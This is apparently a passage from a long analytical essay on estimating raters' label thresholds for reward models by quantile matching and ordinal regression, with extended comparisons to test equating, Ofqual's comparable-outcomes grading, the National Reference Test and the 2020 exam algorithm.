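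The criteria may also change while the rater is working. Suppose a rater labels 500 clips with a criterion that puts half of them in "bad", then becomes stricter and puts 70% of another 500 similar clips there. Overall, 60% of the labels are "bad", so matching the threshold to all 1,000 labels puts it at the 60% point, which the rater never used. The label totals alone can't show whether the rater's criteria changed.

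### Did the criteria change, or did the clips?

Suppose a rater calls 30% of one batch of clips "bad" and 50% of the next. The rater may have become stricter, or the clips may have got worse. On a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a criterion of −0.52 has 30% of the clips below it. There are two simple ways to raise that share to 50%:

| Explanation | Average quality | Criterion | Share of "bad" |
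|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 0 | −0.52 | 30% |
| The rater became stricter by 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| The clips became worse by 0.52 | −0.52 | −0.52 | 50% |

The frequencies depend only on the distance between the criterion and the average clip, so any combination of shifts that adds up to 0.52 fits equally well. For example, the rater could be stricter by 0.26 and the clips worse by 0.26. Statisticians call the criterion "not identified", meaning that even an unlimited number of labels would not determine it.

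More labels on the scale don't help locate a rater's criteria unless we also know the shape of the quality distribution. For any set of criteria and any label frequencies, some distribution of quality fits both. If the frequencies are 50%, 30% and 20%, half of the clips could lie below the first criterion, 30% between the two and 20% above the second, wherever the criteria are. *Robust Ranking of Happiness Outcomes* (2019) makes the related point that, in surveys, stretching the hidden scale and moving the cut-offs with it leaves every answer unchanged.

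Economists have debated this problem because they use such surveys to compare groups. Bond and Lang (2019), in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales*, conclude that answers such as "very happy" and "not too happy" show which of two groups is happier on average only under strong conditions that are unlikely ever to hold. Kaplan and Zhao (2025), in *Comparing latent inequality with ordinal data*, agree that groups cannot be compared without some restriction on how their thresholds differ, but show that a fairly weak restriction can be enough.

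Their example is people's ratings of their own health. Earlier research found that older adults are somewhat more likely than younger ones with similar physical limitations to call their health good, so their thresholds for good health are lower. If older adults still report poor health more often, lower thresholds can't explain it, and at least part of the older group must be less healthy than the corresponding part of the younger group. The same reasoning applies to clips. If there is good reason to think a rater hasn't become stricter, a rise in "bad" labels means some of the clips have got worse. Otherwise, the rise could come from stricter rating or worse clips.

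Psychologists have the same difficulty even when they know which item got which response. In *Sensory and decision-making processes underlying perceptual adaptation* (Witthoft, Sha and colleagues, 2018), six people judged whether faces looked happy or sad. After looking at a happy face, they were more likely to call the next face sad. The faces might have looked sadder to them, or they might have needed less evidence to answer "sad". Witthoft and colleagues therefore also measured how long each answer took, and concluded that both the perception and the evidence needed had changed. *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* likewise explains that a single curve of responses can't separate a bias in perception from a bias in the decision.

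This second ambiguity does not affect label predictions. A rater who sees every clip as 0.52 better than a reference rater does would give the same labels as one whose criteria are all 0.52 lower than the reference rater's, so the same thresholds describe both. *Identifying causal effects with subjective ordinal outcomes* (2022) calls the choice between such descriptions "a matter of normalization" in models where a person's thresholds and error term add together. Changes in the clips must still be distinguished from changes in the rater, because a threshold has to stay in place when the clips get worse and move when the rater becomes stricter.

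The reward model's scores can distinguish these two cases if the scores are accurate and on the same scale for both batches. If the clips have become worse by 0.52, the scores in the second batch fall by 0.52, and matching puts the threshold at −0.52 again. If the rater has become stricter, the scores stay the same and the threshold rises to 0. So the label frequencies give information about the criterion only when combined with the scores. Rescaling each batch separately removes that information, because both cases then give the same spread of scores between 0 and 1, with the threshold in the middle.

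This relies heavily on the reward model, which learned its scores from the same rater's labels. If the rater became stricter and training lowered the newer clips' scores in response, the change in labels would look like a change in the clips. Evidence from outside the ratings would avoid this circularity. In survey research, *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) uses new experiments to study directly how people use response scales.

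### Is the rater's criterion the right standard?

Even a perfect estimate of a rater's criterion shows only where that person draws the line, not whether performance above it is good enough for some purpose. Michael Kane, a specialist in educational testing, makes a similar distinction for professional exams in The Bar Examiner (2002). A passing score is a point on the exam's scale, while a performance standard describes the competence a candidate needs, such as being ready to practise law. To defend a passing score, examiners have to show that it reflects the standard and that the standard is reasonable.

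In Kane's opening example, the US National Institutes of Health lowered its cut-off for being overweight in June 1998 from a body mass index of 28 to 25. For an adult who is 5 feet 6 inches tall, the cut-off fell from about 170 pounds to about 155. The change reclassified 29 million Americans as overweight. As with the eggs, matching could have recovered either cut-off from the number of people classed as overweight, but it couldn't have shown which was better for judging health. The officials relied on evidence linking weight to illness to decide that.

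Kane and Kane (2018), in *Standard Setting 101*, argue that pass marks are "set rather than 'found' or estimated", so they should be judged by whether they achieve their purpose without unacceptable drawbacks. A rater's criterion, by contrast, exists before anyone tries to measure it, so an estimate of it can be accurate or inaccurate.

Matching gave the first rater of the ten clips a threshold of 0.8 for "good" and the second a threshold of 0.425. Both thresholds can be accurate, since two people can have different criteria. But if "good" is supposed to mean that a robot walks well enough to use around people, at least one threshold is wrong, because they classify the clips at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 differently. An engineer could check the thresholds against that standard by measuring how often the robot falls at each level of predicted return, but not by counting the clips each rater called "good".

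## Does ordinal regression avoid the assumption?

Quantile matching ignores which clip got which label. Ordinal regression can use that information because it fits the thresholds to the individual labels, given each clip's score. Label frequencies still matter, and they alone determine the thresholds when there are no scores, or when one common version of the model is used without estimating how consistent the rater is.

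### The cumulative link model

The standard model, which the statistician Peter McCullagh set out in 1980, gives the probability that a clip with predicted return *R* receives label *j* or a lower one:

$$\Pr(\text{label} \le j \mid R) = F\big(\beta\,(t_j - R)\big).$$

Here *F* is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, and β is a positive slope. Agresti (2013), in *Modeling Ordinal Categorical Data*, derives the model from a hidden quantity that equals a predicted part plus a random error, where a large β means small errors. For ratings, the hidden quantity is the rater's impression of the clip. The rater gives label *j* or lower when the impression is no higher than $t_j$, so $t_j$ is the rater's criterion on the reward model's scale.

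If the errors follow a bell curve, the model is a cumulative probit. The more common cumulative logit uses $F(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. With β = 10 and the matched thresholds of 0.425 and 0.8, the clip at 0.5 has probability 0.32 of being labelled "bad", 0.63 of being labelled "ok" and 0.05 of being labelled "good".

White and colleagues' formula is an adjacent-category logit rather than a cumulative one. Peyhardi, Trottier and Guédon (2014), in *A new specification of generalized linear models for categorical data*, point out that such models can't be directly interpreted in terms of a hidden quantity. Their thresholds are the points where two neighbouring labels are equally likely, whereas a cumulative logit's thresholds are the points where the probability of "label *j* or lower" is one half.

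Statisticians usually fit either model by maximum likelihood, choosing the thresholds and slope that make the rater's labels most probable. This is the same as minimising cross-entropy loss, which White and colleagues use for the reward model but not for the thresholds.

### With no scores, only frequencies remain

Suppose nothing distinguishes one item from another, so every item has the same score, 0, and β is 1. The most likely thresholds are then

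$$t_j = F^{-1}(P_j),$$

where $P_j$ is the cumulative share of labels up to *j*. This is quantile matching with an assumed distribution, as in the cancer patients' questionnaire.

Agresti's example is a trial of 802 patients with bleeding around the brain. Doctors recorded one of five outcomes for each patient, from death to good recovery, and 194 patients died. In a cumulative logit model with no predictors, the first threshold is −1.142, which is ln(194/608), the log-odds of dying.

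Psychologists use the same calculation as a first step towards the polychoric correlation, which estimates how strongly two hidden quantities are related when each is observed only through ordered answers. Olsson (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Polychoric Correlation Coefficient*, describes two ways to estimate it. The quick way sets each question's thresholds from how often each answer was given, assuming a bell curve, then estimates the correlation with those thresholds fixed. The other estimates the thresholds and the correlation together, which Olsson calls formally more correct.

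The shortcut barely changes the estimated correlation. In simulated samples of 500, the two estimates never differed by more than 0.0043. But this result does not carry over to a rater's criteria, because the simulated quantities did follow a bell curve and the thresholds only had to describe each answer's position within the group that gave it.

### What changes when there are scores

With scores, each threshold has to satisfy an equation that involves individual clips. Kosmidis (2012), in *Improved estimation in cumulative link models*, gives the general form. For threshold *j*, it reduces to

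$$\sum_{i:\ \text{label } j} \frac{f_{ij}}{\Pr_i(j)} = \sum_{i:\ \text{label } j+1} \frac{f_{ij}}{\Pr_i(j+1)},$$

where $\Pr_i(j)$ is the model's probability of label *j* for clip *i*, and $f_{ij}$ is the steepness of *F* at $\beta(t_j - R_i)$.

Each clip with label *j* pulls the threshold between *j* and *j* + 1 up, and each clip with label *j* + 1 pulls it down. The pulls balance at the best threshold. In a cumulative logit, a "bad" clip pulls on the first threshold with a strength equal to the model's probability of a higher label for that clip. A "bad" clip far below the threshold therefore has almost no effect, while one far above it pulls with a strength close to 1.

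For the usual choices of *F*, these equations have a single solution. If the rater never uses a middle label, the thresholds on either side of that label coincide, as they do in White and colleagues' rule. The cumulative model then gives the label a probability of zero, whereas White and colleagues' formula can give it a probability of one third.

The adjacent-category logit has simpler equations. If the thresholds are free and there is one slope β for all of them, the log-odds of label *j* + 1 against label *j* are $\beta(R - t_j)$. Setting the derivatives of the likelihood to zero gives

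$$\sum_i \Pr_i(j) = n_j \qquad \text{for every label } j,$$

where $n_j$ is the number of clips the rater gave label *j*. The model's probabilities for each label add up exactly to the rater's total. (White and colleagues' version has no such guarantee, because its thresholds come from matching and also determine its slopes.)

In a cumulative logit model with scores and three or more labels, the fitted probabilities of a label usually add up only approximately to the number of times raters used it. When Agresti adds the dose each patient received to the model, the fitted probabilities of death add up to about 193.6, while 194 patients died. The gap is tiny here, but it can be much larger if the slope is wrong.

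### Shuffling the labels

Two sets of labels for the ten clips show what each method uses. In the first, the rater calls the lowest five clips "bad", the next three "ok" and the top two "good". The second is the same except that the clip at 0.1 is "good" and the clip at 0.9 is "bad", so the totals are still five, three and two.

| Method | Thresholds, labels in order | Thresholds, two labels swapped |
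|---|---|---|
| Quantile matching | 0.425 and 0.8 | 0.425 and 0.8 |
| Adjacent-category logit, β = 10 | 0.444 and 0.800 | 0.444 and 0.800 |
| Cumulative logit, β = 10 | 0.432 and 0.817 | 0.509 and 0.734 |
| Adjacent-category logit, β estimated | approach 0.425 and 0.8 | 0.82 and 0.87 |
| Cumulative logit, β estimated | approach 0.425 and 0.8 | 0.48 and 1.08 |

Unlike quantile matching, the cumulative logit gives different thresholds after the swap, even with a fixed slope. At the new thresholds, the clip at 0.9, now labelled "bad", pulls the first threshold up with a strength of 0.98, and the clip at 0.1, now labelled "good", pulls the second down with a strength of 0.998. With the slope still at 10, the fitted totals become 5.64, 1.84 and 2.52, far from five, three and two.

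Maximum-likelihood thresholds don't always depend on which item received which label. In an adjacent-category logit with fixed scores and a fixed slope, they depend only on how many times the rater used each label, so shuffling the labels among the items doesn't change them. The same is true of a cumulative logit with two labels, because both models are then ordinary logistic regression.

When the slope is estimated rather than fixed, both models depend on which label goes with which score. The swapped labels follow the scores only loosely, so the estimated slope is about 1.3 in the adjacent-category logit and 2.6 in the cumulative model. The cumulative model's second threshold is above 1, so even the best clip has less than a 50% chance of being labeled "good". Quantile matching has no parameter that would reflect this loss of consistency.

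If the labels instead follow the order of the scores, a steeper slope always makes the labels more probable, so the slope estimate grows without limit and both models' thresholds approach the midpoints that White and colleagues choose. This problem can be easy to miss in software output. In a wine-tasting experiment that Kosmidis describes, the program correctly reported that it had converged, but gave one threshold a standard error of about 193,000 because the best estimate was infinite.

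### Adding up probabilities or counting labels

In the adjacent-category logit with swapped labels and an estimated slope, the probabilities of the three labels, summed over the clips, are exactly five, three and two. But if we give each clip its most probable label, eight clips are "bad", two are "good" and none is "ok". The probability of "ok" is between 0.23 and 0.34 for every clip. These probabilities add up to three, but every clip has another label that is more probable.

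This also happens in practice. *AutoScore-Ordinal*, which presents a method for building medical scores, reports that the better of its two example models would most likely never assign a new patient to the second outcome category.

The estimate of the criterion depends on which total we match. In our earlier example, the rater's criterion for "good" is 1.28 on a bell curve of quality, and the rater's impressions have a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rater calls 12.6% of the clips "good", so quantile matching puts the threshold at 1.15. If we know the size of the error and instead choose the threshold so that the probabilities of "good" average 12.6%, we get the correct value of 1.28, because the probabilities allow for clips that the rater labelled "good" by mistake.

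Label totals can locate a criterion even when the rater makes mistakes, if the scores are accurate and the size of the mistakes is known. Ordinal regression can estimate that size from the individual labels. It also handles changes in the mix of clips. If average quality rises by 1, the matched threshold moves from 1.15 to 1.25, but a correctly specified probit still gives 1.28.

### The scores still have to be right

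The probit succeeds in that example because the scores equal the true quality. Suppose instead that the rater makes no mistakes and the reward model's score is the true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The matched threshold is still 1.81, but a probit puts the threshold at 2.56, even further from the rater's criterion.

That number is a sensible threshold for finding clips that are more likely than not to exceed 1.28 in quality, but not for matching how often the rater says "good". A clip with a very high score probably owes some of that score to luck, and on average its true quality is only half its score. It therefore needs a score of 2.56 to have an even chance of exceeding 1.28 in quality. Only 3.5% of clips score that high, although the rater calls 10% "good".

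If we halve all the scores, so that each one is the best prediction of the clip's quality, the likelihood threshold becomes 1.28 and the matched one 0.91. The same clips stay above each threshold. A reward model trained well on the rater's labels may produce scores more like these halved ones, which would favour likelihood. But the likelihood method's adjustment depends on the mix of clips. On the original scale, if the average quality rises by 1 and the errors stay the same, the likelihood threshold falls from 2.56 to 1.56, although the rater's criterion hasn't changed.

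The model can also be wrong about the labels. The usual cumulative logit uses the same slope at every threshold. Edlinger, Van Smeden and colleagues (2021), in *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes*, simulated data in which the effect of a predictor varied between categories, and found that models with a single slope often gave poor probabilities even when fitted to large datasets. *Non Proportional Odds Models are Widely Dispensable* (2020) describes a more flexible model with an extra term for people who tend to choose the middle or the ends of a scale, but fitting it requires data that can separate this habit from the quality of the items.

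Finally, a model that learns both its scores and its thresholds from one rater's labels still can't separate a stricter rater from worse clips.

### Thresholds for comparing two answers

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applies ordinal regression to reward models for chatbots. Annotators compared two answers to the same prompt and chose one of seven labels, from −3 (the first answer is much worse) to +3 (the first answer is much better). The model gives each answer a reward, and six thresholds divide the possible differences between the two rewards into seven intervals. These thresholds show how large a difference must be to count as "slightly better" or "much better", but not whether either answer is good.

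They test the negative log-likelihood of a cumulative logit and the all-threshold loss. The all-threshold loss treats each threshold as a separate yes-or-no question and adds a penalty if the reward difference is on the wrong side of that threshold or too close to it. A prediction that is wrong by three levels is on the wrong side of three thresholds and gets a penalty for each.

The all-threshold loss turns out to use less of the data than it seems to. If the rewards are fixed and there is no other penalty, setting its derivative for threshold *l* to zero gives

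$$\sum_i \sigma(\zeta_l - s_i) = N_l ,$$

where σ is the logistic curve, $\zeta_l$ is the threshold, $s_i$ is the reward difference and $N_l$ is the number of labels at or below the threshold. Only the totals appear, so shuffling the labels would not move the thresholds. In the actual training the rewards also change, and they do depend on the individual labels.

Both losses have the problem that arose with the ten perfectly ordered clips. Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if every comparison is already in the right interval, multiplying all rewards and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. They therefore add a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. In a test, the thresholds kept growing throughout training without the penalty but settled with it. The engineer must also choose the penalty's strength, however. Kosmidis objects to such penalties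 partly because the result depends on the chosen strength and on the units of the parameters.

Their most successful version also makes the thresholds symmetric, so that $\zeta_{-l} = -\zeta_l$. This is reasonable if swapping the two answers merely reverses the label. It reduces six thresholds to three and rules out any tendency to favour the first answer.

### What the chatbot experiments found

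Afsharrad and colleagues trained three language models on each of two public datasets, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and compared their methods with three existing ones that use fixed adjustments for the strength of a preference. On two benchmarks, the symmetric likelihood version had the best average score in 7 of the 12 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark. This modest advantage is weak evidence about the thresholds, because both benchmarks test only whether the better answer gets the higher reward.

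Predicting the strength of a preference does require thresholds. For this test, they froze the reward models trained with the three existing methods and then fitted thresholds to them by likelihood. They compared the results with a model that had learned its rewards and thresholds together, using 448 test comparisons from HelpSteer2:

| Training | Average error in levels | Exactly right | Within one level |
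|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and thresholds together | 1.060 | 29.7% | 72.5% |
| "Soft label" rewards, thresholds afterwards | 1.725 | 12.9% | 47.8% |
| "Margin" rewards, thresholds afterwards | 2.181 | 16.1% | 48.7% |
| "Scaled" rewards, thresholds afterwards | 2.667 | 10.9% | 37.1% |

The paper also gives higher figures, about 55% exactly right and 85% within one level. These come from the HelpSteer3 validation set, so they are not a second measurement of the result in the table.

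Afsharrad and colleagues attribute the difference in the table to learning the thresholds jointly. But the rewards also differed, because each model was trained with a different loss. To isolate the effect of the thresholds, they could have frozen the joint model's rewards and fitted new thresholds to them. The comparison methods are also surprisingly weak. Two of them are exactly right less often than picking one of the seven labels at random, which would be right 14% of the time.

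Afsharrad and colleagues mention in the appendix that, for the frozen reward models, they also tried placing the thresholds at quantiles of the reward differences, and that fitting the thresholds by likelihood consistently did better. This is close to the test missing from White and colleagues' work, since the rewards stay the same and only the thresholds change. Afsharrad and colleagues don't report the results for quantiles, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

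### Did the thresholds absorb the annotators' bias?

In another experiment, Afsharrad and colleagues changed between 25% and 100% of the training labels by one level. The average score stayed between 0.808 and 0.846 on the RewardBench benchmark, compared with 0.843 for the original labels, and between 0.647 and 0.673 on RM-Bench, compared with 0.654. Replacing all the labels with random ones reduced the scores to 0.532 and 0.452, about what guessing would achieve. They call the one-level changes "systematic shift noise" and conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic biases.

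The experiment doesn't support that conclusion, because each altered label moved up or down with equal probability. An annotator who consistently exaggerates would move labels in a predictable direction, whereas these changes largely cancel out. They also never reverse a preference, since a label of +1 can only become 0 or +2. So it's unsurprising that the models could still tell which answer was better. Their predictions of preference strength on unaltered validation data also remained accurate, which is good evidence that the method tolerates inconsistent labels.

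Moving the thresholds can account for a rater's bias in some cases. Suppose a rater starts giving every clip one label higher, except those already at the top. The old boundary between "bad" and "ok" becomes the boundary between "ok" and "good". A cumulative model can fit the new labels by lowering its thresholds and keeping its scores fixed, so its ranking of the clips doesn't change. Quantile matching would also lower its thresholds, because the rater now uses the higher labels more often.

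The symmetric model in the noise experiment could not make this kind of adjustment. If annotators always leaned one level towards the first answer, all six thresholds would need to move in the same direction, but symmetry forces each pair to move in opposite directions. Adding a constant to every reward wouldn't help, because the constant cancels when the model subtracts one reward from the other. A better test would shift every label one way and fit the version with six independent thresholds.

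## What do test equating and exam grading assume when they match distributions?

The average mark on a 40-question test rises from 27 one year to 30 the next, with new questions each time. Kolen (1988) points out in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology* that the second group of students may have known more, the second set of questions may have been easier, or both. Testing programmes deal with this by equating, which converts marks on one version of a test, called a form, into equivalent marks on another. One equating method, quantile matching, needs evidence other than the marks of how the two groups of students compare.

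### Equipercentile equating

Equipercentile equating uses the same formula that converts an AI judge's scores to human ones. A mark of *x* on Form 2 becomes the Form 1 mark at the same percentile, $e(x) = F_1^{-1}(F_2(x))$, where $F_1$ and $F_2$ are the cumulative distributions of marks on the two forms. Suppose ten students take each form and their marks, from lowest to highest, are:

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
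|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form 1 | 12 | 15 | 17 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| Form 2 | 14 | 18 | 20 | 22 | 24 | 25 | 27 | 29 | 31 | 35 |

A 24 on Form 2 drops four marks to become a 20 on Form 1, while a 31 drops only one to become a 30. A simpler method, mean equating, would subtract the difference between the two averages, 2.6 marks, from every Form 2 score. Equipercentile equating lets the difference in difficulty vary across the scale, but it needs more test-takers to be reliable. Kolen's real example uses more than 3,000 people who took one of two forms of a maths test for American college applicants. There, a 20 on Form 2 was worth about 17 on Form 1, and a 25 was worth about 23.

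The formula would give the same results if the two forms were equally hard and the ten students who took Form 2 were better at maths. Each of those students would then wrongly lose between one and four marks.

Kolen describes a programme that tests people in February and August and rescales each month's marks to an average of 50. If stronger students tend to come in August, a student who knows this can earn a higher score for the same performance by taking the test in February. The rescaling also hides whether students are improving over the years, because the average is always 50.

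### Equivalent groups and anchor items

The safest way to rule out differences between the groups is to give both forms to the same people. Half take Form 1 first and half take Form 2 first, so that tiredness and practice don't favour either form. Alternatively, staff can alternate the two forms around the exam room, as they did for the maths test. With enough people, the two groups should then be equally able. Under either design, any difference between the distributions of marks must come from the forms, apart from chance, so the formula is valid.

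Both designs require two forms at the same sitting, which is often impractical. Many programmes instead give different forms to different groups and include some shared questions, called anchor items, in both forms. Because both groups answer the anchor items, their results on those items show how the groups differ. The handbook *Educational Measurement* (2026) calls this design NEAT, for "nonequivalent groups with anchor test".

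In Kolen's example, Group A averages 72 out of 100 on Form 1 and Group B averages 77 on Form 2. The forms share 20 questions, of which Group A gets 13 right on average and Group B gets 15. Group B therefore seems stronger, which probably explains at least part of its five-mark lead.

One way to use the anchor is the chained equipercentile method, which applies quantile matching twice. It converts a Form 2 mark into an anchor score within Group B, then converts that anchor score into a Form 1 mark within Group A:

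$$e(x) = F_{1A}^{-1}\Big(F_{VA}\big(F_{VB}^{-1}(F_{2B}(x))\big)\Big),$$

where *V* stands for the anchor items, and *A* and *B* for the groups. Suppose that 77 on Form 2 and 15 on the anchor are both at the 50% point in Group B. In Group A, suppose an anchor score of 15 is at the 70% point, and so is a mark of 77 on Form 1. A 77 on Form 2 is then worth 77 on Form 1. Without the anchor, matching the 50% points of the two groups would have turned it into about 72.

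Different methods can give different answers about which form is harder. Group B leads by 10 percentage points on the 20 shared questions but only 5 on the whole test, so a crude comparison suggests that Form 2 is five marks harder. Kolen then supposes that a standard statistical method puts Group B four marks ahead on either form, which makes Form 2 one mark easier. The methods make different assumptions about how performance on the shared questions carries over to the other 80, and those assumptions can't be fully tested from the marks because nobody took both forms.

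A badly chosen anchor can make equally able groups look different. Suppose Group A gets 70% of algebra questions and 80% of geometry questions right, while Group B gets 80% and 70%. On a test with equal numbers of each, both groups average 75%. If three quarters of the anchor items are algebra, Group A scores 72.5% on them and Group B scores 77.5%, so Group B looks stronger. Kolen therefore recommends that the anchor be a miniature version of the whole test.

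Equating is harder when the groups differ greatly. Wang, Lee and colleagues simulated groups of different ability in *Comparison of Equating Methods*, so they knew the correct conversion. When the groups differed substantially, the chained method was less biased than frequency estimation, but frequency estimation nearly always had less random error. Frequency estimation assumes that people with the same anchor score would do equally well on a form regardless of their group. In Cambridge Assessment's *The biggest equating study in the world ever*, smoothed equipercentile equating worked well when samples were large and the groups differed little.

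Psychometricians also require the conversion to be the same for every group of people, a property called population invariance. *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests* (Dorans and Holland, 2000) treats this as part of the definition of equating and proposes two measures of how far conversions differ between groups. In the algebra and geometry example, if one test contained only algebra and the other only geometry, an average algebra score of 70% would correspond to 80% in geometry for Group A, but 80% would correspond to 70% for Group B, so no single conversion would be right for both. For forms that measure the same thing, Kolen cites two studies that found similar conversions across a wide range of groups.

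### Comparable outcomes in England

Students in England take exams called GCSEs at about 16, and many take A levels at about 18. Exam boards write new papers every year and then set grade boundaries, the lowest marks that earn each grade. The students in different years are not randomly equivalent groups, and the papers contain no anchor items. Ofqual, the exams regulator, instead uses an approach called "comparable outcomes", which assumes that if this year's students are similar to earlier ones, about the same share should get each grade.

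Ofqual does not fix the shares in advance. For each subject, the boards group earlier students by their previous results and record how many in each group reached each grade. GCSE predictions have traditionally used national tests at the end of primary school, and A level predictions use GCSE grades. The predicted share of this year's students with grade *k* or better is

$$Q_k = \sum_d w_d\, m_{dk},$$

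where $w_d$ is the share of this year's students in group *d*, and $m_{dk}$ is the share of earlier students in that group who reached grade *k* or better. The boards then look for a boundary that gives approximately this share, though examiners also review students' work.

An example in Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) divides students into ten groups. In the top group, 78.6% had earned at least an A, compared with 44.8% in the second. If a subject drew half its students from each of these two groups, the predicted share earning at least an A would be 61.7%. If 60% came from the top group, the prediction would rise to 65.1%. But if better teaching helped both groups, the prediction would stay at 61.7%, and matching it would require raising the grade boundary, which would cancel out the improvement.

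Previous results therefore substitute for anchor items, but they measure the students before the course begins. The approach can adjust for students who start out stronger, but it assumes they then make the same progress as earlier students.

Ofqual's *Setting GCSE, AS and A Level Grade Standards* (2014) explains why it accepted this limitation. When a syllabus changes, the first students have fewer past papers and teachers who know the new syllabus less well, so they tend to do worse. For the new A levels of 2001 and 2002, regulators and exam boards decided that these students should get the grades they would have got under the old syllabus.

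The boards then had to avoid making that allowance permanent. Alastair Pollitt, an assessment researcher, suggested that examiners for a maths exam had accepted weaker work in 1986 because the syllabus was new, then forgotten about the allowance in 1987 and used the 1986 work as their standard. If this happened with every new syllabus, grades would keep rising without any improvement in learning. In 2011, Ofqual made the boards prioritise comparable outcomes in later years of a syllabus as well.

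Examiners' judgement was not precise enough to replace the statistics. In one experiment that Ofqual describes, the same students sat easy, medium and hard papers, and examiners judged that their work on the easy paper deserved higher grades. In another, examiners ranked work within the seven-mark range where they would normally look for a boundary. None of the 36 correlations between their rankings and the marks was statistically significant.

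GCSE results stopped rising after the change, but this is weak evidence that earlier rises had been spurious, because comparable outcomes would have kept results fairly steady even if students had improved. The international PISA tests provide better evidence. The UK's average maths score was 495 in 2006 and 494 in 2012, and its science and reading scores did not change significantly either. Ofqual still accepted that its approach made real improvements harder to recognise. Paul Newton, an assessment specialist who has advised Ofqual, told Tes, a magazine for teachers, that the approach "works on the default assumption that there is no change".

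### The National Reference Test

Since 2017, a sample of students has taken the National Reference Test in English or maths a few months before their GCSEs. More than 13,500 students took part in 2026, according to Ofqual's *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026). Every question appears in two of its subject's eight booklets, and some questions are reused from year to year. These repeated questions serve as anchor items, which the GCSE exams lack.

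*National Reference Test results digest 2026* (Burge and Benson, 2026) explains that the test's thresholds originally came from quantile matching. In 2017, 19.9% of students earned grade 7 or above in GCSE maths, where 9 is the highest grade. The test's designers set the grade 7 threshold at the level of ability that 19.9% of that year's sample exceeded. This was reasonable because the sample represented the same year group that had earned the grades. Since then they have kept the threshold fixed and used the anchor items to put each new year's students on the same scale. If they had matched the sample to 19.9% every year, the test could never have detected a change in the share of students reaching grade 7.

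| Year | Maths, above the grade 7 threshold | English, above the grade 4 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 19.9% | 69.9% |
| 2019 | 22.6% | 66.0% |
| 2020 | 24.4% | 68.3% |
| 2022 | 21.2% | 65.8% |
| 2023 | 20.0% | 66.1% |
| 2024 | 22.3% | 65.1% |
| 2025 | 22.2% | 66.9% |
| 2026 | 23.9% | 66.1% |

In August 2026, Ofqual told exam boards to take the improvement in maths into account. The boards set lower boundaries for grades 5 to 9 than they otherwise would have, so slightly more students got higher grades. This was apparently the first time the test had changed GCSE results. According to Tes, it would have done so in 2020 if the exams had gone ahead.

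Although the fall at grade 4 in English was also statistically significant, Ofqual made no adjustment there because it did not see a clear and sustained trend. That reason is hard to reconcile with the results since 2017. English has been three to five percentage points below its 2017 level for five years in a row, whereas maths was back at its 2017 level in 2023.

The starting year matters a great deal here. Students first took the current GCSEs in 2017, and performance usually dips in the first year of a new exam. Ofqual therefore also compares the 2026 maths result with 2019, by which time it expects schools had got used to the exam, and finds a rise of 1.3 percentage points. Each maths estimate has a margin of error of 1.3 points, so the margin for the difference is about 1.8, and the rise could be due to chance. The case for raising maths grades therefore depends heavily on the comparison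 with 2017. English has barely changed since 2019, so the case for leaving its grades alone is stronger if the comparison starts in that year.

The anchor also has weaknesses. Students in 2026 reported making less effort on the test than students in 2017, and Ofqual thinks this may explain part of the fall in English. Burge and Benson report that two English questions no longer worked as anchor items in 2026. Markers had applied a different standard to one, and recent news may have influenced students' answers to the other.

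The reference test covers only two GCSE subjects, so Ofqual still relies on predictions elsewhere. For A level maths in 2026, Ofqual's *Summer 2026 data exchange procedures in England* base the prediction on students who took GCSEs in 2021 and A levels in 2023.

### Grading without exams in 2020

In March 2020, the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic and asked Ofqual to keep the distribution of grades similar to that of earlier years. For each subject, teachers sent the exam boards the grade they judged each student would probably have achieved and a ranking of the students within each grade. The boards then used a statistical model to predict the distribution of grades at each school and gave those grades to students in order of rank.

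Ofqual illustrates the calculation with a school that had 89 A level students in one subject between 2017 and 2019. The model starts with their actual results, $c_k$. From their GCSE grades, it then calculates the results they would have achieved if they had made the same progress as students nationally, $p_k$, and does the same for the 2020 students, $q_k$. If everyone's GCSE grades are available, the school's predicted share with grade *k* or better is

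$$P_k = c_k + (q_k - p_k).$$

If some are missing, the model makes the adjustment in brackets smaller.

| Grade or better | Actual, 2017–2019 | National rate, 2017–2019 students | National rate, 2020 students | Prediction for 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6.7% | 5.2% | 6.5% | 8.0% |
| A | 19.1% | 18.8% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| B | 42.7% | 38.3% | 43.7% | 48.1% |
| C | 74.2% | 62.6% | 68.1% | 79.7% |

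With 31 students in 2020, 22.8% is about seven, so roughly the top seven in the teachers' ranking would get an A or A*. The teachers' proposed grades would not affect this. Those grades counted for more only for small groups, where the school had fewer than 15 students on average or too little data for a reliable prediction.

The model had a ranking of the 2020 students, but its grade frequencies came from earlier students at the same school. GCSE grades could show that the 2020 students had started from a higher level, but no exam or anchor item measured what they had learned since. If a school had no A* grades in the previous three years and its new students had similar GCSE results, the model would predict no A* grades in 2020, however good the school's best student was.

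Ofqual considered allowing for schools whose results were improving, but decided against it because past trends predicted later results poorly. In an earlier study of GCSE results, only 0.8% of schools improved by more than the national average change in both 2015 and 2016. This is a good reason not to assume an improving school will keep improving, but it doesn't help a school whose students really were better in 2020.

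Ofqual's main defence was that teachers' grades were too generous, and more so at some schools than at others. Using them unchanged would have raised the share of A* grades at A level from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and the share at B or above from 51.1% to 65%. Earlier research had also found that teachers were better at ranking students than at predicting their exact grades. Predicted and actual grades correlated at 0.76 to 0.85, although about a third of the predictions were too high.

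Ofqual also reported that 96.4% of the calculated grades were the same as the teacher's grade or within one grade of it. But close to 40% of A level grades came out lower than the teacher had proposed, mostly by one grade, and one grade can decide whether a student gets a university place. Ofqual's test of the model on 2019 data has the same problem, because Ofqual counted predictions within one grade as accurate. By that measure, the model was right for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 A level subjects.

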